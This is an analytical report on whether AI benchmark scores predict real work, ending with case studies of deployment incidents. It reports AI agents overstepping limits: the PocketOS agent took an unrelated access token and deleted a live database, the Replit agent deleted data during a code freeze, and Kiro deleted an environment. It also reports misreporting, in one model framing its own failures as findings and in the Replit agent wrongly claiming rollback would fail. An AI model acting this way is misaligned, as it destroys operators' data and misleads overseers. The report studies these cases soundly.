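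Outsiders can't check the marking, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Berndt and colleagues point out that a language model judges quality against preset criteria, and that researchers still need to establish how well such marks reflect real quality. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the marking rules guard against one form of cheating by giving a run zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution.

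### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the jobs of its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

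Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes. Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed it.

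The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Epoch dropped one simple task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, a record at the time.

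An overall index can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation of models, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points behind on software engineering. Such differences, along with skills the benchmarks don't cover, may account for part of the 17-point gap at Epoch.

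The sample was only 11 tasks from one research organisation. With so few tasks, a 17-point gap could come from a modest advantage on every task, or from two tasks that one model did almost perfectly and the other failed completely. The standard was also demanding. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor, and a firm might be happy to pay for that.

Hong also found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the main findings. They preferred their own output to better human work. A model that reviews its own work may therefore approve results that an organisation's staff would reject.

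### Code changes and reverts at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

The steady revert rate is encouraging evidence from real work, because the firm would probably have had to undo a larger share of changes if the extra code had been full of obvious faults. But a steady rate still means more reverts in total, and each one takes someone's time. If developers used to submit 1,000 changes a month and reverted 2% of them, they undid 20. If they now submit 2,000 and revert the same share, they undo 40.

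Reverts capture only some of the failures. Developers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. They may keep clumsy code because removing it would be too much trouble, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of output. In an example of Goodhart's law, developers who have to double it can split their work into smaller pieces.

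The firm's developers also had to review all these changes. Michels and colleagues cite data from development teams whose code review time rose by 441%, and field experiments in which developers using AI completed 26% more tasks a week. These findings can both be true, because a developer who finishes more tasks also gives colleagues more code to check.

Open-source maintainers have faced this extra work too. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's rewards for security bug reports after false reports written by AI took up too much of the maintainers' time. He also praised the work of skilled people who had used AI to find serious flaws. The Rust project has banned "vibecoded" contributions, meaning code whose author relies on AI and doesn't read the result.

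### From code to released software

A merged change is only useful once it reaches users. The MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The difference could arise even if the additional code was good. Before a release, people also decide what to build, test the product and fix problems, and AI may speed up this work much less than coding. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time for a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and the other work takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was. The team can then make 1/0.77, or 1.3, times as many releases. These assumptions are invented, but they reproduce the 30%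 increase without any loss of quality.

Alternatively, some of the activity may have been rework, or code that nobody ended up using. The number of releases doesn't show which explanation is right, and a minor correction counts equally in it with a major new version. Downloads are a closer measure of what users want, but they also depend on marketing and competition, and they exclude software that a company uses only internally.

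Michels and colleagues observe that measured benefits tend to shrink as researchers look at broader outcomes. They suggest that AI produces real gains on new code, but that these shrink or even reverse on old, complicated projects. They add that no study they reviewed was designed to test this. If they are right, a firm's results will depend partly on how much old code it has, which a single benchmark score can't reflect.

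### Incident rates

For a firm with live customers, the most important outcome is often how many outages, data losses and security breaches its software causes. Michels and colleagues collected cases in which AI-written software failed after deployment, but stopped adding cases once they had established a pattern. Their collection is evidence that such failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

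Calculating an incident rate also requires counting the changes that caused no trouble. Suppose a firm has 10 incidents a month from 1,000 changes, and 15 a month from 2,000 changes after it adopts AI. The rate per change has fallen from 1% to 0.75%, but customers experience 50% more incidents. The firm could truthfully publish either figure. To learn whether the AI was responsible, it would have to compare AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty, which is hard when most changes contain some of both.

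Serious incidents are rare, so this comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose human-written changes cause one serious incident per 1,000 and AI-written changes cause two. A firm would need about 23,500 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reverts are more common and so easier to study, but counting them misses much of the harm.

Open-source projects could provide some of the missing data. Michels and colleagues note that the Linux kernel now requires contributors to label AI-assisted changes. The project's history is public, so outsiders could compare how often developers revert or repair labelled and unlabelled changes. The comparison would be less reliable if some contributors left off the label.

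## Whether rankings carry over from one set of tasks to another

A firm choosing between models only needs to know which will do best at its work. A benchmark could therefore overstate every model's success rate and still be a good guide, as long as the models with the highest scores are also the best at the firm's tasks. This is the strongest argument for relying on benchmarks, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

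### Rank correlation

Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how well an order carries over. Suppose five models take two tests.

| Model | First test | Second test | Rank on first | Rank on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 61% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 86% | 64% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 79% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 70% | 38% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 55% | 21% | 5 | 5 |

Every model scores at least 22 points lower on the second test, but only A and B change places. To calculate Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, take the difference between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For n models without ties,

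ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the sum is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. For A, B and C alone, ρ is 0.5, and for A and B it is −1. A firm usually chooses among the best models, so a high correlation across strong and weak models may not help it much.

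### Image classifiers on new test sets

The best-known case of a stable order comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The later models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely tuned them to the old tests. Accuracy probably fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

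Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise very different. The main model designs of previous years ranked identically on both. But they trained each design on the new pictures before testing it, so their result is evidence that designs keep their rank when retrained on new data. It doesn't show that a finished model keeps its rank on unfamiliar tasks.

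### A general factor behind benchmark scores

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

One explanation is that a single general ability, or factor, lies behind all the scores. To estimate it, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put the columns on a common scale. They then look for one ability number per model and one weight per benchmark that together reproduce the table as closely as possible:

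score of model m on benchmark b ≈ weight of b × ability of m.

If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, one number per model would reproduce very little of the table of scores. Researchers can judge whether a second or third factor is real by checking whether it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in a table of random numbers.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to twelve benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run on 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Only one factor passed the comparison with random numbers. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

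The number of factors varies with the data and method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, but some pairs of benchmarks are only weakly correlated. The correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 0.04. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, so the exact values are unreliable.

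Zhu also tested how well the other benchmarks predict one left out of the analysis. Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work. Zhu left out each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the models' average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 81%. This strongly supports the view that benchmarks predict each other, although the prediction was easier because the eleven included the other three economic benchmarks.

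Much of this agreement exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. Zhu concludes that a ranking of models released months apart largely follows an axis that tracks release date. Epoch AI warns that comparing very old models with new ones inflates correlations, because almost any benchmark will put them in the same order. The correlations are likely to be lower among models released within the same few months, which are the models buyers usually need a benchmark to choose between.

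### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and estimates it from whichever benchmarks the model has taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2. A model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 2.5 should score 73%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same α, the second model should score 27%.

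Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and α values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

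Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores, which combine results from many benchmarks, predict METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified was a less accurate predictor than guessing the average for every model. A score that combines many tests is evidently a more reliable predictor than a score from one test, even a realistic one.

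Time horizons also come from test tasks, so this is still not a comparison with everyday work. Repeating it with the current index would not be an independent check, because the index includes METR's time horizons, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The same list includes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests based on paid work.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark scores and compared it with the rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.70 across 69 models. The paper calls this its least informative check, because almost any competent measure would pass it. Single tests can agree less well with people's votes. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, were not necessarily the ones people preferred.

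Tests designed for a particular job may predict performance in that job better than general tests do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) created benchmarks for individual occupations and compared scores on them with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, and the new benchmarks matched or beat general ones in most comparisons. The study used only about ten models, so its evidence for an advantage is modest.

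### What the general factor means for new tasks

Whether an index predicts performance on unusual work depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once.

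Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds, but the difference matters to a firm whose work no developer has trained models to do. In the deep world, the model with the highest index should also do well at that firm's work. In the contingent world, the index is a poor guide to the firm's work because it reflects how much effort developers put into other tasks.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in its data was strength in agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's models of the time. This pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence. But it shows how two models with similar index scores can differ on particular work, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch AI's own tasks.

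### Preserving a ranking with fewer tasks

Running agents on a full benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined whether a subset of tasks would rank agents in the same order as the full set. It used existing results from eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

Ndzomga chose the tasks using one group of agents, then used them to predict other agents' scores on the full benchmark. In some tests, the new agents used a scaffold that no agent in the first group had used, or had joined the leaderboard later. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable. They explained 90% of the variation in the easiest condition and 54% in the hardest. Even with an unfamiliar scaffold, the selected tasks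 put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

The simple rule of keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved worked well. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Tasks that almost all agents pass or almost all fail do little to distinguish between agents.

The study compares each benchmark with a part of itself, so it provides good evidence that a benchmark can be shortened, but no evidence that its ranking holds on a different benchmark or in real use. Ndzomga also argues that rankings are easier to defend than scores, because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the order of the models. That is true only if the distortion affects all models equally, and contamination may affect some more than others.

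### The AssetOpsBench contest

The AssetOpsBench contest of 2025 provides striking evidence of poor transfer. Participants built agents for maintaining industrial equipment, with tasks such as finding sensor data for a chiller or listing the faults a temperature sensor could detect. One track tested planning and the other tested execution of a fixed plan. Teams competed on 11 hidden tasks and received public scores. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 new tasks.

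The contest had 149 registered teams, but far fewer produced entries that the organisers could compare. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report these results:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
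| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The ranking of teams in planning partly carried over, though the average score fell by 11 points. The ranking in execution did not carry over at all. The team that led on the public execution tasks dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, and two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%, while the average score hardly changed.

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to support a claim that strong. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so it includes both a strong negative relationship and a moderate positive one. With only 11 tasks, each one is worth nine points, and an agent that succeeds 55% of the time has a margin of error of about 29 points on each test. The leader's fall was a difference of three tasks. Every entry also used the same model,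 Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared the software teams had written around it, not models of different ability.

The retrospective gives two correlations between public and hidden planning scores. One is 0.69, across all 20 entries. The other, in an appendix, is 0.62, with a p-value of 0.04 but no stated number of entries. The appendix probably uses only the 11 teams that completed both tracks, because a correlation of 0.62 would give a p-value of 0.04 with 11 entries and about 0.004 with 20. Either way, public planning scores did help to predict the hidden ones.

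### A proposal to reward results that carry over

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) cite the contest in arguing that leaderboards should take account of predictive validity, here meaning how well a ranking on one set of tasks forecasts the ranking on another. They also cite Bandel and colleagues, who found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. One benchmark can therefore be anything from a poor guide to another to a good one. In the five-model example, a correlation of 0.3 could mean that A falls from first to fourth while C rises from third to first.

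The proposal has three tests. The first ranks agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and checks the ranking on the rest. The second leaves out a type of equipment, for example by ranking agents on chillers and checking the ranking on hydraulic pumps. The third rewords the tasks, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details. A rank correlation below 0.85 on at least two tests would support the claim that current rankings don't transfer.

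A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't rank individual agents. To rank them, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* suggests taking each agent's average score and subtracting penalties for results that vary between tasks and for ranks that vary between tests. The paper doesn't specify how large the penalties should be, and nobody has yet run the planned study.

Chance alone lowers a correlation when a test has few tasks, so rankings from two sets of 11 tasks could easily fall below the 0.85 threshold even if the agents' true order were the same on both. The planned study would need enough tasks to rule this out. All three tests stay within one benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that it has no data on outcomes such as how often human operators overrule an agent. It cites the ImageNet study as a case where rankings failed to carry over, although Recht and colleagues found that the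 order barely changed.

Some disagreement between benchmarks comes from how familiar each model is with the type of task. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the same models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had some training on the type of problem in the test. Benchmark rankings might therefore be more reliable for a firm that plans to train a model on its own tasks than for one that uses the model without further training.

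### Why small leads mean little

Even on the same benchmark, a small lead may be due to chance. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 5 points if they come from separate sets of tasks.

When both models take the same tasks, a comparison task by task is more precise. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to separate them, so only the disagreements count. If b is the number of tasks that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves, the lead is larger than chance would usually produce when roughly

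|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

Suppose one model solves 400 tasks and another solves 390. If they disagree on 60 tasks, split 35 to 25, the threshold is 15.2, so chance could easily explain the lead of 10. If they disagree on only 20, split 15 to 5, the threshold is 8.8 and the same lead is probably real.

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared entries from 2023 to 2025 on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. The top two on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Among the top thirty, the researchers compared each entry with the next one down and could not tell which was better in any of the 29 pairs. The two entries in a pair typically differed by only one task in the total solved, but there were typically 61 tasks that one solved and the other did not.

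The leading agents also tend to solve the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 to separate them. Removing the other 336 tasks would make the scores look further apart, but Liu and colleagues found that it would not separate any more neighbouring agents, because a task-by-task comparison already ignores those tasks. If neighbouring agents in the top ten kept disagreeing at the same rate, telling them apart would typically take about 26,000 similar tasks.

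Larger gaps in score are still informative. Of the 435 pairs among the top thirty entries, 194 differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and 41 did afterwards. On the full SWE-bench test, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs could be told apart. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing groups of similar entries instead of exact ranks. They also caution that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove two agents are equal, and that one run per entry doesn't capture the variation between runs.

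The same reasoning applies to the newer results from Vals AI, where Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and the seventh-placed model failed 25. If the seventh model failed all the tasks that Opus 5 failed and ten more, a lead this large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the two models had no failed tasks in common, it would arise about 15% of the time. We can't tell from the totals alone which case is closer to the truth.

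The choice of scaffold can also matter more than a small lead between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a far wider range than the 44 tasks that separated first place from thirtieth. The order of some scaffolds also depended on the model, with one doing better than another on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse on GPT-4o. A firm should therefore compare models in the scaffold it intends to use, on enough tasks to detect the differences that would affect its decision. Liu and colleagues estimate that with 100 tasks per model, a firm could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, unless it compares the results task by task.

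## Costly errors in live systems and the part benchmark scores played

Benchmark scores could contribute to a costly error by influencing how much a firm lets a model do without asking. A firm may choose a model because of its high score, then trust it enough to grant it wider permissions and review less of its work. If the model later meets a situation the test never contained, such as a password that doesn't work on a live system, there may be nothing to prevent it from doing damage.

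To show that a benchmark score contributed to a loss in this way, an investigator would need evidence that the firm relied on the score, that it loosened its controls as a result, and that tighter controls would have prevented the loss. Public accounts of failures include plenty of detail about the controls but very little about the choice of model.

### How scores enter decisions

AI companies use benchmark scores to market their models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's pitch for that model included leading results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, HLE (a set of expert-level exam questions) and GDPval-AA (which is based on paid work). Ganhotra writes that SWE-bench Verified scores also appeared in vendors' sales presentations, briefings for executives and companies' plans for adopting AI.

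Some advertised scores come from tests that buyers can't inspect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no information about the tasks.

The best evidence from buyers is a survey of 100 chief information officers. According to Ganhotra, it found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of how companies select a model. The scores may not decide the choice, because price, security and existing contracts also matter.

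Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes leaders who pick the model at the top of a leaderboard and require their teams to use it. In its account, when a team's work later gets worse, nobody suspects the new model, because it had the higher score. The article is one practitioner's description of this pattern. It gives no data and names no company where this happened.

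Firms also use AI tools for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking whether they did. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use.

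### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what followed.

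The agent found that its credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. One of its instructions was not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume isn't a command in git, the program that tracks changes to code, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, though its purpose did. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it should have asked first. Models compose such explanations after the event, so they are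 weak evidence of what led to the action.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately.

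The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have another copy, kept offsite in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive, and that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. The deletion therefore caused a weekend of disruption and emergency work, but no permanent loss of the three months of data. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface too.

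The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post, published the next day, places it on a Friday afternoon, one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April, but Leib treats Saturday 25 April as the day of the incident.

Crane wrote that PocketOS was using "the best model the industry sells", to preempt the objection that he should have used a better one. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* interprets the remark the same way. But Crane mentioned no benchmark and didn't explain how he had chosen the model. Benchmark results may have contributed to its reputation, but no document shows that he chose it because of a score.

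The next step in the suspected chain has even less support. Trust in the model wasn't why PocketOS gave the agent account-wide access, since Crane didn't know the token allowed it. He told Leib, "I thought we were protected", which suggests he was relying on the safeguards around the agent.

Anthropic's own safety tests gave buyers a more useful warning than any benchmark score. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that many of the model's capabilities were the best in the industry, but that it had become more "overly agentic" when operating a computer. The company judged that this didn't affect its decision to release the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another finding, from internal use, of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", which closely resembles what the agent did at PocketOS.

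### Replit and a later deletion by Claude Opus 5

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Beatrice Nolan reports in Fortune that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, 2025).

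The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it also had access to the live data, and no technical control enforced the freeze. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

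Lemkin described his use of Replit as an experiment. Nolan's report mentions no benchmark score, and wanting to test a new product is an obvious reason to use it without one.

Both of these models are now old, but newer ones can make similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. Opus 5 also led SWE-bench Verified, but no task in that benchmark requires a model to tell a live database from a test one, so its high score is consistent with this mistake.

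### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, a system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to examine their costs went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and could make changes without the second approval that Amazon normally requires.

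Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. The fault affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems. It also called the Financial Times's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, though it had earlier told the newspaper only that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

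The two accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on whether the cause was the agent's decision to delete the environment or the permissions that allowed it. Neither mentions a benchmark. Kiro is Amazon's own product, and the company wanted its staff to use it, so a leaderboard is unlikely to be why they did.

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before managers met to discuss the outages.

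On 2 March, Amazon showed customers wrong delivery times, lost nearly 120,000 orders and recorded about 1.6 million website errors. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* quotes Business Insider's report that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor. Amazon couldn't recover the orders from customers who had shopped elsewhere.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The statement gives no date, so this may not have been the 2 March incident. Amazon describes the cause as unrelated to AI, but Last Week in AWS, a publication that follows the company, considers this a poor defence because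 the AI tool supplied the bad advice. The publication also blames the lack of safeguards against one person acting on such advice.

The error in that incident got through even though a person stood between the tool and the live system. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that in some of the failures, the rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the company's response, a 90-day period of stricter controls on about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it, according to NDTV.

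*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. A rule covering every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, would be consistent with that denial.

### The Epic sepsis model

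A case from before AI agents were common offers much better evidence about the score itself. Epic Systems makes software for patient records, and hundreds of US hospitals used its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing yields 0.5.

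*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of those, missing 67%. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

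The study shows that a developer's figure can fail to hold at a new hospital even when the task is the same, but not that hospitals adopted the model because of that figure. Many already used Epic's record system, so a built-in tool would have been convenient whatever its accuracy. A missed alert also doesn't necessarily mean a missed diagnosis, because doctors recognise sepsis without the model too.

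### Excess permissions as a rival explanation

Many people who commented on the PocketOS deletion blamed the set-up. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticised the storing of the token and Railway's practice of making tokens so powerful. Amazon made a similar argument about its own access controls in its replies. The table lists what is known about the choice of tool in each case and the control that could have limited the loss.

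| Case | Known reason for using the tool | Control that could have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Founder considered the model the best; cited no score | A restricted token, or delayed deletion |
| Replit | Entrepreneur was trying out the product | Separate live and test databases |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Company's own tool, with a target for AI use | Narrower permissions, or a second approval |
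| Amazon, March 2026 | Company's own tool, with the same target | Effective two-person approval |
| Epic sepsis model | Not documented | A trial on the hospital's own patients |

The evidence for the right-hand column is strong, especially in the PocketOS case. If the token had only allowed domain changes, the agent could have made the same bad decision without deleting anything. Delayed deletion would have let Crane reverse the deletion in minutes.

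But the agent's conduct mattered too. The token did no harm while it sat in the file, and an agent that stopped to ask about the mismatched credentials would not have used it. Either a better control or a better decision would have prevented the loss, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause. Controls are usually more practical to fix, because a firm can change a token's permissions in an afternoon but can't retrain Claude.

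The rival explanation is also compatible with part of the suspected chain, in which trust in a score leads a firm to grant excess permissions. The PocketOS token and the misconfigured role at Amazon look like ordinary mistakes that could have happened with any model. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention". That may reflect trust in the tool, but nothing connects that trust to a benchmark.

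No published document shows that a benchmark score drove the decision in any of the five cases. Firms rarely publish their reasons for choosing a tool, so scores may still have influenced them. Based on the survey of chief information officers, scores probably have some influence on purchases in general, but there is no documented link between those purchases and weaker controls.

### What incident reports can't establish

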